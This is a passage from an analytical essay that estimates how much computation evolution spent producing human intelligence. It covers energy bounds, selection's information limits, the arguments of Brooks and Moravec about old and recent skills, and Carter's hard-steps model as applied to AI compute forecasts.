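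Ahuja and Schmidt thought this ceiling was much too high and replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a person. A human body uses about 100 watts and its brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, so each joule of food supports about 10^13 FLOP. A second version in their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, counts only the energy used by the brain. The upper bound is 2 × 10^40 FLOP for the body version and 6 × 10^40 for the brain version. Their best guesses are far lower, at 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

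The new conversion doesn't explain the whole revision. The Earth's energy supply over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, which would give 4 × 10^46 FLOP at 10^13 FLOP per joule. Getting down to 2 × 10^40 also requires assuming that only about one joule in two million powers animals, which may be too strict. At the same efficiency, Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would take 10^12 watts, as much as ten billion people use, or about one part in 130,000 of the Earth's supply. That share seems possible, even though plants capture well under 1 per cent of sunlight and animals get only some of that. The revised bound is therefore not a good reason to reject the nematode count.

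### Whether the side branches count

The argument for the larger tallies is that a search includes its failures. Six hundred million years ago, nothing showed which small animal's descendants would become intelligent. Many lineages were evolving at once, and several of them might have ended in intelligence. Counting only the lineage that succeeded would therefore understate the size of the search.

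But a lineage should count as part of the search only if it had some chance of leading to intelligence. The nematodes alive today are not our ancestors, and a lineage that still has only a few hundred neurons after half a billion years was unlikely to produce a human brain. Excluding nematodes still leaves fish, which are much better candidates because one line of fish did lead to us. Fish alone have performed about 10^41 FLOP since the first vertebrates. To get a much lower figure, one has to argue that nearly all fish lineages also had no real chance of leading to intelligence.

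It also matters that the side branches evolved in parallel. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, John Schulman argued in a comment on Erdil's post that running many independent computations and picking the best is much less useful than running one of them for longer. He was discussing evolution on many planets, but the point applies equally to many lineages on one planet.

A simple model shows how much the total computation can change when every lineage is counted instead of one. Suppose intelligence requires only one lucky change. A million lineages will then reach it a million times sooner on average than one lineage would, so the total computation is the same. Now suppose it requires ten changes in a fixed order, each taking one unit of time on average. A single lineage needs ten units on average. Any given lineage has about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing within 1.3 units, so with a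 million lineages, one of them probably will. The search is only about eight times faster, but it uses about 130,000 times as much computation as one lineage run to the end.

If intelligence resulted from a long sequence of changes, most of the work in the side branches was duplication that an engineer with time to spare could avoid. But the ancestor tally is not a safe estimate for that engineer, because it measures how long the successful lineage took when many were evolving at once. In the model, a lone lineage would need about eight times as long.

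Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, remarked that anyone rerunning evolution would start with small brains and scale up, but would use only a fraction of the computation on the small ones. Nearly all of Cotra's total, by contrast, comes from animals with about 300 neurons. Kokotajlo was imagining a project with 10^35 FLOP available, which is a millionth of Cotra's total and about the size of the ancestor tally.

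Simulating small animals would take even more computation if their environment had to be simulated too. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that Cotra's estimate covers only neurons, although evolution tested whole animals in a complex environment. One of Sempere's examples of a simulated environment is the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware that can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running it for a billion years would add only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible under every tally in the table.

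That figure is for one shared world. If each animal needed its own surroundings of that quality, a nematode's would take 50 million times as much computation as the nematode itself, while a hominin's would take about a thousandth as much as the hominin's brain. Sempere's objection could therefore raise the total for all animals enormously but leave the hominin total almost unchanged.

### Lives and generations

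Counting computation gives a human life far more weight than a worm's. Counting lives weights them equally, which makes sense if each animal is one candidate that selection accepts or rejects. The number of lives is the number of animals alive at one time, multiplied by the length of the span and divided by the length of a life. The table below assumes lifespans of a month for a nematode, a year for a fish, ten years for a primate and 30 years for a hominin.

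Counting generations along the human line gives the number of rounds of selection our ancestors went through. Worden estimates 100 million generations in 500 million years, an average of five years each. The table uses five years per generation before the split from the chimpanzee line and 24 years after it.

| Start | Group tally (FLOP) | Lives in the group | Generations on the human line |
|---|---|---|---|
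| First neurons | 2 × 10^41 | 7 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^8 |
| First vertebrates | 1 × 10^41 | 5 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^8 |
| First primates | 7 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^7 |
| Split from the chimpanzee line | 3 × 10^34 | 7 × 10^10 | 2.7 × 10^5 |
| Growth of the hominin brain | 2 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^10 | 1.0 × 10^5 |

The gap between the earliest and latest starts is seven orders of magnitude in FLOP, about twenty in lives and about three in generations. The gap in lives is so wide because nematodes are extremely numerous and die young, and each one counts as much as an animal with a far larger nervous system. Even moving the start from neurons to vertebrates, which hardly affects the FLOP total, cuts the number of lives by a factor of ten million.

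Lives are the natural unit for someone who thinks the search was slow because it had to try so many candidates. But the number of lives is a poor guide to the computation required, since testing a worm takes far less than testing an ape. Generations suit a search in which each improvement has to spread before the next can build on it. In that case, adding more animals helps only a little, as in the model with ten changes, and the hominin period looks short however it is counted, with less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the generations since the first neurons.

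### How much selection can learn in a generation

A count of generations doesn't show how much evolution gained in each one. Biologists have tried to measure the gain in bits. If half of a population has blue eyes and half brown, and selection leaves only blue, the population has gained one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If selection leaves only a variant that one individual in 16 carried, the population has gained four bits.

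Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, tied this gain to its price. Replacing one variant of a gene with a better one means that carriers of the old variant leave fewer descendants, and the resulting loss of fitness is called the substitutional load. Kimura showed that information accumulates in proportion to this load. He put the load at 0.199 per generation, which converts to

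0.199 / ln 2 = 0.29 bits per generation

He estimated that, at that rate, the ancestors of higher animals had gained about 10^8 bits in 500 million years, which implies a generation of about a year and a half. With Worden's five-year generations, the gain would be about 3 × 10^7 bits.

Worden reached a similar limit by another route. If a pair has n offspring and two survive to breed, selection can do no better than choose the best two out of n, so the long-term gain is at most

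log2(n / 2) bits per generation

Four offspring allow one bit per generation and sixteen allow three, and those bits have to cover immune defences, limbs and everything else. As an illustration, Worden allots a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain, which makes ten million bits since brains began. On these assumptions, he concludes that people share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates, and that the hominin brain grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits.

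The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex greatly raises the limit. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. In a random population, the number of good bits varies between individuals by roughly √G, so removing the lower half raises the average by about that much. Mating then reshuffles the genomes and restores the variation. The gain with sex is on the order of √G bits per generation, compared with about one bit without it. For a genome with 10^8 useful bits, that is 10^4 bits per generation.

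Worden calls the assumption that good bits add up absurd. A chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme in it to work, so the fitness it gives is more like a product than a sum. But MacKay's model needs only the ranking of individuals, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum without changing that ranking. Changes that are useful only in combination with others are a more serious problem. Brains probably need many of those, but many traits also depend on large numbers of genes with small and nearly additive effects.

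A more general result supports MacKay on the main point. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved that the gain per generation is at most

2 × N × C

for a sexual population in which selection acts on both parents. N is the population size, and C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, also in bits. The older limits are tight because they assume strong selection. To push a variant through a population quickly, selection spends most of its effort on speed, and each unit of cost yields as little as one bit. Weak selection on many genes at once can yield up to N bits for the same cost. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) likewise finds that Kimura's relation holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination, the reshuffling of genes that comes with sex.

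A simulation raised similar doubts. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued for a strict limit, but an addendum describes a simulated sexual population that did not match that limit. In a second version of the program, the amount of information that selection could maintain scaled as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues give the same relation for weak selection in populations with many new mutations.

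For the 270,000 generations since the split from the chimpanzee line, the limits differ greatly. The last row assumes 10,000 breeding individuals and a cost C of 0.1 bits.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Bits since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, brain only | 0.1 | 3 × 10^4 |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 8 × 10^4 |
| Worden, whole body | 1 | 3 × 10^5 |
| MacKay, with sex | 10^4 | all 10^8 useful bits within about 10^4 generations |
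| Hledík and colleagues | up to 2,000 | up to 5 × 10^8 |

Kimura's rate allows hominins about 10 kilobytes of new information, or a few pages of text. The bound that Hledík and colleagues proved allows thousands of times more, although evolution could fall far short of it because much of selection only preserves existing information by removing harmful mutations. Worden may still be right that the human brain contains little new design, but the strict limit doesn't establish this because it fails for sexual populations like ours.

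Worden also uses bits to argue against Berwick and Chomsky's proposal that a single mutation produced Merge. If Merge needed 24 bits of new design, the chance of getting them at random would be one in 2^24, or about one in 17 million. Among roughly 2^13 people, the chance that anyone would get them is about one in 2,000, and Worden rejects the account on this basis. But that is the chance for one generation. Berwick and Chomsky allow 140,000 years, or nearly 6,000 generations, so if each generation were an independent trial, the change would be expected to occur about three times. The argument works only if Merge needed many more bits. At 40 bits, the chance over the whole period is about one in 20,000.

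Counting the positions in a genome that selection preserves is an unreliable way to measure the information selection has created. In humans, selection resists changes in at least 7 per cent of the genome, which comes to about 50 megabytes or 4 × 10^8 bits. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows the problem with a model in which every position in the genome affects how useful every other position is. A population that starts with a random genome of five million positions gets stuck after only about 17 improvements, because any further single change would make things worse. Selection now protects every position, so the method gives ten million bits, even though evolution has changed almost none of the positions. Real genomes also have interactions of this kind, though they are less extreme.

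Larger brains perform more FLOP, but under the strict limits they don't gain a species more bits. A generation of apes gains no more information than a generation of fish with the same number of surviving young. At Kimura's rate, the whole human line since the first neurons performed about 3 × 10^27 FLOP for each bit it gained, and the hominins performed about 4 × 10^29. Individual apes and humans used most of that computation to live their lives.

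## The argument that most of the difficulty came before the apes

Hominins have existed for only about 1 per cent of the time since the first neurons. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from proportions like this in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He said that evolving animals that could sense, move and survive must have been much harder than evolving language and reasoning, because the first took billions of years and the second took very little time after that. If he was right, a count that starts with the hominins leaves out nearly all of the search.

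### Brooks's timeline

Most AI researchers of the 1980s built programs that reasoned with symbols, and left the link between those symbols and the physical world for later. Brooks started with the physical world, building robots whose sensors connected almost directly to their motors. He used the history of life to defend this approach, both in 1990 and in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*. The table shows his 1990 dates as stages.

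| Stage | Brooks's dates (million years ago) | Length (million years) | Share of the time since the first cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells to first vertebrates | 3,500 to 550 | 2,950 | 84% |
| First vertebrates to first primates | 550 to 120 | 430 | 12% |
| First primates to the predecessors of the great apes | 120 to 18 | 102 | 3% |
| Predecessors of the great apes to humans | 18 to 2.5 | 15.5 | 0.4% |
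| Humans to the present | 2.5 to 0 | 2.5 | 0.07% |

Brooks dated agriculture to 19,000 years ago, writing to less than 5,000 years ago and expert knowledge to the last few hundred years. He concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once an animal can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to stay alive and reproduce.

This inference treats time as a measure of difficulty:

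share of the difficulty in a stage = length of the stage / length of the whole span

Hominins account for 6.5 million of the 600 million years since the first neurons, or 1.1 per cent. If difficulty is measured by time, starting the count with the hominins instead of the first neurons leaves out 99 per cent of it. The share left out is smaller if difficulty is measured by computation, since hominins performed nearly a third of the computation along the human line.

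Some of Brooks's dates are wrong. Primates are probably closer to 70 million years old than 120 million, and agriculture is closer to 12,000 years old. Correcting these dates shortens the later stages, which helps his case.

The top row of the table is a bigger problem for Brooks's argument, because most of the time on his timeline passed before any animal had a nervous system. Single cells can sense and swim, but the largest changes of that period were in the cell itself, such as photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells. If time measures difficulty, the most difficult part was building a good cell, and an engineer can skip much of that. The argument is more relevant to AI if it starts with the first neurons, and even then far more time passed before the apes than after.

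Brooks considered another reading of the same dates, in which symbols were the key invention and everything moved quickly once evolution had them. That would mean AI researchers could skip the slow early part and start with symbols. He rejected this reading because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots like his. That was reasonable evidence in 1990, but it came from robotics, and the dates fit both readings equally well.

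His robots also showed that a crude version of moving and reacting is easy to build, so any difficulty in animal movement must lie in doing it well. Two of the robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars that avoided obstacles and chased moving objects, and each ran on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

### Moravec on old and recent skills

Moravec's version of the argument centred on how well animals see and move. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could easily match adults at draughts but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection had improved these older skills for up to a billion years, whereas abstract thought was "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". In his view, abstract thought felt difficult only because people were not yet good at it.

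In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec later divided the mind into layers by age. People invented step-by-step procedures within the last ten thousand years. The social instincts beneath them arose over several million years of hominin life, and the machinery for perceiving and moving came from the much older vertebrate line.

Brooks and Moravec usually appear together, but Brooks's claim is about how hard the early abilities were to find, while Moravec's is about how good they have become since. Selection might have found a crude eye quickly and then improved it for 500 million years. An engineer would then find the modern eye very hard to match, even though the original search was short. The improvement also continued in the primates and the apes, so Moravec's argument doesn't put all of the work before them.

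Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, pointed out that a skill's age alone doesn't show how strongly selection acted on it. Selection improves a skill only if animals that are better at it leave more descendants. Communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that there was little selection for communication before human culture took off, because an animal gains little from communicating well while the rest of its species does it badly.

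### Animal abilities as the main obstacle

The argument is still popular among researchers who work on both brains and machines. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour cannot be told apart from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. The 27 authors, who include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, called matching the perception and movement of animals "the bulk of the work" in developing general AI and expected the remaining step to human level to be "considerably smaller".

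The paper bases this conclusion on Moravec's remark about the new trick. It joins the remark to an earlier phrase of his, about reasoning depending on older skills, and reverses their order. This doesn't change his meaning, but he was stating an opinion, and the quotation adds no evidence for it. A better argument in the paper is that animals quickly evolve the skills they need in a new environment, which suggests that nearly all animals share a core of abilities that is easy to adapt. It is less clear that the change from ape to human was the same kind of adaptation.

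Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), holds a similar view. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and he called language "a small veneer". In a later interview, Patel quoted him as saying that getting to the squirrel would be most of the way to AGI. That claim is about building intelligence rather than understanding it, and engineers often build things before anyone understands them well. Sutton also seems to rate language models higher than the word "veneer" suggests. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

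Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, disagrees with Sutton about what to build. In *Andrej Karpathy*, his October 2025 conversation with Patel, he said that today's models are more like "ghosts" than animals because they come from imitating what people have put on the internet. But he reasoned about evolution much as Brooks had. Bacteria existed for two billion years before complex cells appeared, so he thought that step was probably hard. Animals have existed for about a tenth of the Earth's lifespan, and on that timescale he suggested that intelligence was perhaps "not too tricky". Yet he was still surprised that intelligence evolved at all, and especially that any species came to accumulate culture, because he would have expected animals to go on "doing animal-like things". His surprise implies that at least some of the difficulty came after animals appeared,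 even though his argument from timescales places it earlier.

### What current AI shows

AI has developed unevenly, roughly as Moravec's explanation would suggest. In 2025 language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and in 2026 AI systems proved major open theorems. Robots have progressed more slowly. Zador and colleagues judged in 2023 that they were far from animal level at controlling their bodies and handling objects, even in simulation. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan still listed football among tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

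Erdil had predicted this order at the end of 2024, expecting AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and much of software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. AI also lacked some abilities that have nothing to do with movement. Patel noted in his interview with Sutton that most mammals keep learning throughout their lives but the models of 2025 did not, and that almost no animal can do mathematics.

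Narayanan doubts that the paradox describes more than researchers' interests. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, so the tasks they do discuss are bound to look like a paradox. This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law, but it doesn't explain why machines mastered theorems before football. Narayanan also suspects that reasoning isn't a separate skill that a machine can learn without the older abilities it depends on. The theorems machines proved in 2026 are a difficulty for that view, although mathematics has unusually clear rules and he was mainly concerned with open-ended fields such as law.

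The same theorems count against part of Brooks's case. He expected a machine to need a body that could cope with the physical world before its symbols were of much use, but language models became good at reasoning without a body.

The usual reply is that the text that models learned from already contained much of what evolution and culture had found. Karpathy calls training on such text "crappy evolution", meaning a practical substitute that gives a model a starting stock of knowledge and ability. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope explains that this stock built up slowly in nature because a generation of animals performs many billions of steps of learning, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. Humans preserved more of it through culture, and still more once they had writing.

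Movement has no written record comparable to that of mathematics. A zebra foal runs after its mother within minutes of birth, using abilities that evolution largely built in, and no one has written down the signals its muscles receive. It is therefore hard to tell whether mathematics came first because it is a recent skill or because people have written so much of it down.

Two cases help to separate these explanations. Recognising objects is a very old skill, but programs improved dramatically at it around 2012, years before they could hold a fluent conversation. The millions of photographs that people had labelled mattered more here than the age of the skill. Narayanan adds that most of the ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s but needed faster hardware. Chess is a recent skill, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned it in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying any human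 games, so inheritance isn't the whole explanation either.

In both chess and mathematics, a program can easily check whether it has succeeded. Sutton made a related point when Patel raised the Olympiad result, saying that mathematics is like planning within known rules, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. This difference explains the uneven progress of AI at least as well as evolutionary age does, and it has no bearing on how long evolution had to search for an ape.

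### Why a stage can be long or short

The length of a stage depends on more than how rare the necessary mutations are. Suppose the next improvement needs one particular mutation, which arises with probability μ per generation in each of the 2N gene copies that N breeding individuals carry. A mutation with a benefit of s spreads with a probability of about 2s, so the average wait in generations is

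wait = 1 / (2Nμ × 2s) = 1 / (4Nμs)

With 10,000 breeding individuals, a mutation probability of 10^-8 and a benefit of 1 per cent, the wait is 250,000 generations, or about six million years for hominins. If the benefit is only 0.1 per cent and the mutation is just as rare, the wait is 60 million years.

The reward for intelligence may well have risen for hominins. Patel described a suggestion by Carl Shulman and the writer Gwern Branwen that birds' brain design could grow, but a bird with a much heavier brain couldn't fly. Hominins had hands, so a cleverer one could make better tools, and cooking left more energy for the brain. Karpathy added that unpredictable surroundings favour learning, because evolution can't build in the right behaviour ahead of time. If the late stage was short because of favourable conditions like these, its changes may have been no easier than earlier ones.

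Earlier stages may have been long because bigger brains brought little benefit. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) wrote that brain size changed little between the first fish, about 450 million years ago by his dating, and the rise of mammals about 100 million years ago. He attributed this to the slow-moving lives of amphibians and reptiles. His history is rough, but if it is even partly right, more than half the time since the first neurons passed with little selection for larger brains. It would be a mistake to count all of that time as evidence that intelligence was hard to evolve.

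Outside conditions can also delay evolution. Large, active animals need a lot of oxygen, which was scarce for most of the Earth's history. Patel suggested that animal intelligence appeared almost as soon as there was enough oxygen, and that the underlying method might therefore be quite simple. But he also placed squirrel-level intelligence right after the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. Even on Brooks's dates, mammals came 300 million years after the first fish. Competitors may explain part of that delay and may also have slowed mammals' evolution afterward, since most mammals stayed small until the large dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago.

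Population size supports Brooks's argument. There were probably far fewer hominins than ancestral fish, and a rare mutation takes longer to appear in a small population. The hominins therefore can't have needed many very rare mutations unless those mutations brought large benefits. This is stronger evidence than the dates alone that the late changes were easy to find. It also fits the finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size.

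Chance makes any single waiting time hard to interpret. If two steps have the same small probability of happening each year, one will take at least ten times as long as the other in two cases out of eleven. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the hominins' 6.5 million years and the 593 million before them. If each period had been a single step of equal difficulty, the earlier one would have outlasted the later by so large a factor only about once in 90 cases. The earlier period more likely contained many steps, which would make it the larger part of the search even if none of them was harder than the later ones.

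All of this assumes that each step was likely to happen eventually. If some were hard steps, those steps take similar lengths of time on the few planets that complete them all, even when some are much harder than others.

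## What the timing of evolution says about hard steps

The time a hard step took is a poor guide to its difficulty, because observers exist only on the few planets that completed it. The physicist Brandon Carter modeled what those observers should expect to see. His model gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps, which can be used to calculate the chance that any of them falls within a given span.

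### Carter's coincidence

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) started by comparing the about 4 billion years evolution had taken to produce a scientific civilisation with the about 10 billion years in total that the Sun can keep the Earth warm. The first number depends on genes and ecology and the second on the physics of stars, so they could easily have differed by a factor of a million, but they are within a factor of two or three of each other.

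Carter asked how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a civilisation if conditions stayed favourable for ever. Nobody could calculate this, so he considered three possibilities. If the average were far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier, and he could think of no good reason for a long delay. If it were about the same, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. If it were far longer, most planets would run out of time, and the few that produced a civilisation would usually do so after much of their time had passed. That is what we see on Earth, so Carter chose the third possibility and concluded that civilisations like ours are very rare.

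His argument relies on an observation selection effect, a bias that occurs because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Carter illustrated this with a barn losing wheat to either mice or rats. The farmer sets a trap and catches a mouse, but this is no evidence against rats if the trap is too small to hold one. Similarly, the first inhabited planet we examine is bound to be our own, so finding intelligence there doesn't show that it is common.

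In the model, each hard step has a small chance λ of happening per year. The chance that n independent steps have all happened by time t is

(1 − e^(−λt))^n ≈ (λt)^n

The approximation holds while t is much shorter than 1/λ, the average wait for each step. The chance of success therefore grows as the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

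Red dwarfs, which are smaller and dimmer than the Sun, last about a trillion years, or 200 times as long as the Earth's habitable period. With two hard steps, the hard-steps model predicts that a planet orbiting a red dwarf should be 40,000 times as likely to produce a civilisation as the Earth was, and with four steps more than a billion times. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, point out that we nevertheless orbit a different kind of star. If the model is right, something must make red dwarf planets less suitable for complex life by a factor of more than 10,000. Violent flares are one candidate, and researchers may be able to test the idea with climate models.

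### Why hard steps look alike

The economist Robin Hanson explained the model's most surprising consequence with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to open five combination locks in sequence by trial and error. With unlimited time, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost every attempt to open all five within the hour fails, and we hear only about the successes.

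In those successes, the two easiest locks take roughly their usual times. The third takes about 12 minutes on average, and the fourth and fifth about 14 minutes each, although one of them is normally ten times as hard as the other. About 14 minutes are left over at the end. Shulman and Bostrom add that if one of the locks normally took a million years, it would still average well under half an hour in successful runs.

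The reason is that a hard step has almost the same tiny chance of happening in any year of the available period T. If the steps have rates λ1, λ2 and so on, the probability density for any particular set of dates, in the right order, is approximately

λ1 × λ2 × … × λn

No date appears in this expression, so every set of dates is equally likely. The difficulty of the steps determines how often planets succeed, but not when the steps happen on the planets that do. It is as if someone threw n darts at random at a line of length T and numbered them from left to right. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and the average length of each piece is

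T / (n + 1)

One of those pieces is the time left after the last step, so we can estimate n from how long the Earth will remain habitable, without knowing what the steps were.

The pieces are equal only on average. Randomly thrown darts usually land with some close together and others far apart, so the model doesn't predict evenly spaced steps.

### How many hard steps there were

Carter assumed that life on Earth could continue for as long as the Sun burned steadily, which left about as much time ahead as had already passed. This suggested one or two hard steps, which surprised him because the fossil record had given him the impression of dozens. He concluded that many apparently important developments, such as the placenta, were probably unnecessary, since a civilisation could presumably have come from egg-laying animals.

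Climate scientists later found that the Sun's gradual brightening will end complex life much sooner. If 1.1 billion years remain out of a total of 5.5 billion, then

n ≈ 5.5 / 1.1 − 1 = 4

As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report, Watson found in 2008 that four hard steps fitted best. Carter revised his estimate to five or six that year, and Waltham later found that as many as 12 were within the 95 per cent range.

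The range is wide because it depends on a single observation. With n hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least as early as the Earth did is (4.4 / 5.5)^n. That is 21 per cent for seven steps, as Hanson calculated, and 7 per cent for twelve. A single hard step isn't ruled out, since a fifth of successful planets would then finish as late as ours or later. The estimate also depends on how much time remains. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, and the longer figure would reduce the number of hard steps to two or three. Hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely on any of these figures.

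### The chance of a hard step in each span

Suppose that there were six hard steps, that the last has only just finished and that life has existed for 4 billion years. The other five then fall at random over those 4 billion years. If the span is s million years long, each of them has a chance of 1 − s/4,000 of falling before it, so

chance that at least one of the five falls inside = 1 − (1 − s/4,000)^5

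For the first neurons, s is 600, which gives 1 − 0.85^5, or 56 per cent. The table also shows results for four and twelve hard steps. It uses 7 million years ago for the chimpanzee split, the early end of its range.

| Start | Span (million years) | Four hard steps | Six hard steps | Twelve hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons | 600 | 39% | 56% | 83% |
| First vertebrates | 520 | 34% | 50% | 78% |
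| First primates | 70 | 5% | 8% | 18% |
| Split from the chimpanzee line | 7 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Growth of the hominin brain | 2.4 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The chance that the span includes an earlier hard step drops most between the first vertebrates and the first primates. Someone who counts from the first vertebrates should take that chance seriously, whereas a count from the first primates probably avoids such a step.

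These percentages apply if we know nothing about which steps were hard, and biology suggests lower percentages for the early starts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider four candidates: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. The first three happened more than a billion years ago. If they were the only hard steps before human language and intelligence, a count that starts with the first neurons leaves them out.

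### The step from ape to human

The table excludes the last hard step, which falls inside every span because it is assumed to have only just finished. It is uncertain whether the change from ape to human was a hard step. Carter suggested it might have been, and listed a "final breakthrough in cerebral development" as a candidate. Shulman and Bostrom concluded from the model that our ancestors very probably took no more than one hard step after the chimpanzee split, which they put at 6 million years ago. Erdil used the same reasoning to suggest that the change happened too quickly to be a hard step.

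They differ over when the wait for that step began. Suppose it could begin only once there were apes like our common ancestor with chimpanzees, and that about a billion years of habitable time lay ahead. If the step was hard and succeeded within that time, it was equally likely to happen at any point in the billion years. The chance that it happened in the first 7 million is

7 / 1,000 = 0.7%

This makes a hard step unlikely, as Erdil says, though it doesn't exclude one.

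If many kinds of animal could have taken the step, and had been around for hundreds of millions of years before an ape happened to take it, then the time since the chimpanzee split doesn't show how hard the step was. Likewise, if someone wins the lottery after playing for thirty years, the wait was thirty years, even if they bought the winning ticket that morning. The fact that civilisation soon followed doesn't show that the step was easy either, because only easy steps remain after the last hard one.

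Choosing between these readings requires evidence about what other clever animals lacked, and convergent evolution can provide some of it. The fossils favour Erdil's conclusion for a different reason, which is that the hominin brain seems to have grown through many small changes. A series of small improvements that each bring an immediate benefit should not take longer than a planet lasts.

There is also a way for a hard step to be quick even if its wait began with the apes. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a step and dead ends that prevent it. Suppose a hard step has a rate λ and competes with a dead end that has a much higher rate μ. On the planets where the step happens first, its average time is

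1 / (λ + μ) ≈ 1 / μ

If the step would normally take a trillion years but the dead end arrives after 5 million on average, the step will have taken about 5 million years on planets where it succeeded, because it had to happen before the dead end. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall discuss the genetic code as a possible case, because some simpler codes may have been easier to reach but worse at supporting complex life.

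For hominins, extinction is an obvious candidate for the dead end, because their populations were small and every hominin lineage but ours has died out. But nobody has shown that our ancestors were in a race of this kind, and the explanation needs both a very hard step and a threat that arrived at a suitable speed. The explanation weakens Erdil's argument but gives little reason to believe the opposite.

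### How luck changes the cost

Hard steps before the starting date don't affect the cost if the engineer never has to repeat them, but one within the span means that the recorded cost was a lucky draw. The simplest correction is to imagine rerunning evolution on many planets. If p is the chance that one planet succeeds, an engineer needs about 1/p of them:

corrected cost = recorded cost / p

With a chance of one in 10^20, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would become 10^61.

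Erdil worked out a smaller correction by letting one planet run for longer. Because the chance of success grows as the nth power of time, the run has to be longer by a factor of

(1/p)^(1/n)

He took p from a model of Hanson's in which expanding civilisations start roughly a billion light-years apart. A cube with sides that long contains about 10^20 planets. If only one of them produces such a civilisation in about 10 billion years, p is 10^-20 and the correction is 20/n orders of magnitude.

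| Hard steps (n) | Correction (orders of magnitude) | Run must be longer by | 10^41 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 4 | 5 | 10^5 | 10^46 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 10^43 |

The correction is smaller when there are more hard steps. This is because p is the same in every row, so with more steps each one is less difficult, and extra time helps with all of them at once. Erdil took n to be about ten and concluded that a factor of 100 hardly matters compared with the other uncertainties.

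That conclusion depends on several assumptions, and the value of p is the weakest. That value comes from a model of how far apart civilisations are, not from biology. Shulman and Bostrom use one planet in 10^1000 as an example of how rare intelligence might be, and with that value the correction would be 100 orders of magnitude even for ten steps. Erdil recognised that an infinite universe would contain civilisations like ours no matter how small p was.

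Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to infer p from the dates. They fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each would take on average, assuming at first that every order of magnitude between 10^-14 and 10^10 billion years was equally likely. In a version with three steps (the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence), using the dates raised the probability that p is below 10^-24 from 16 per cent to 70 per cent.

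The dates count strongly against quick, easy steps. But they fit an average wait of a hundred billion years about as well as one of a trillion trillion years, so the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose largely determines how small p can be. They acknowledge this and argue that only an unreasonably low limit would reverse their result. They would have had to rule out average waits above 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving on Earth. Their case that intelligence is rare is reasonable, but their figure of 70 per cent depends on the limit they chose as well as on the dates.

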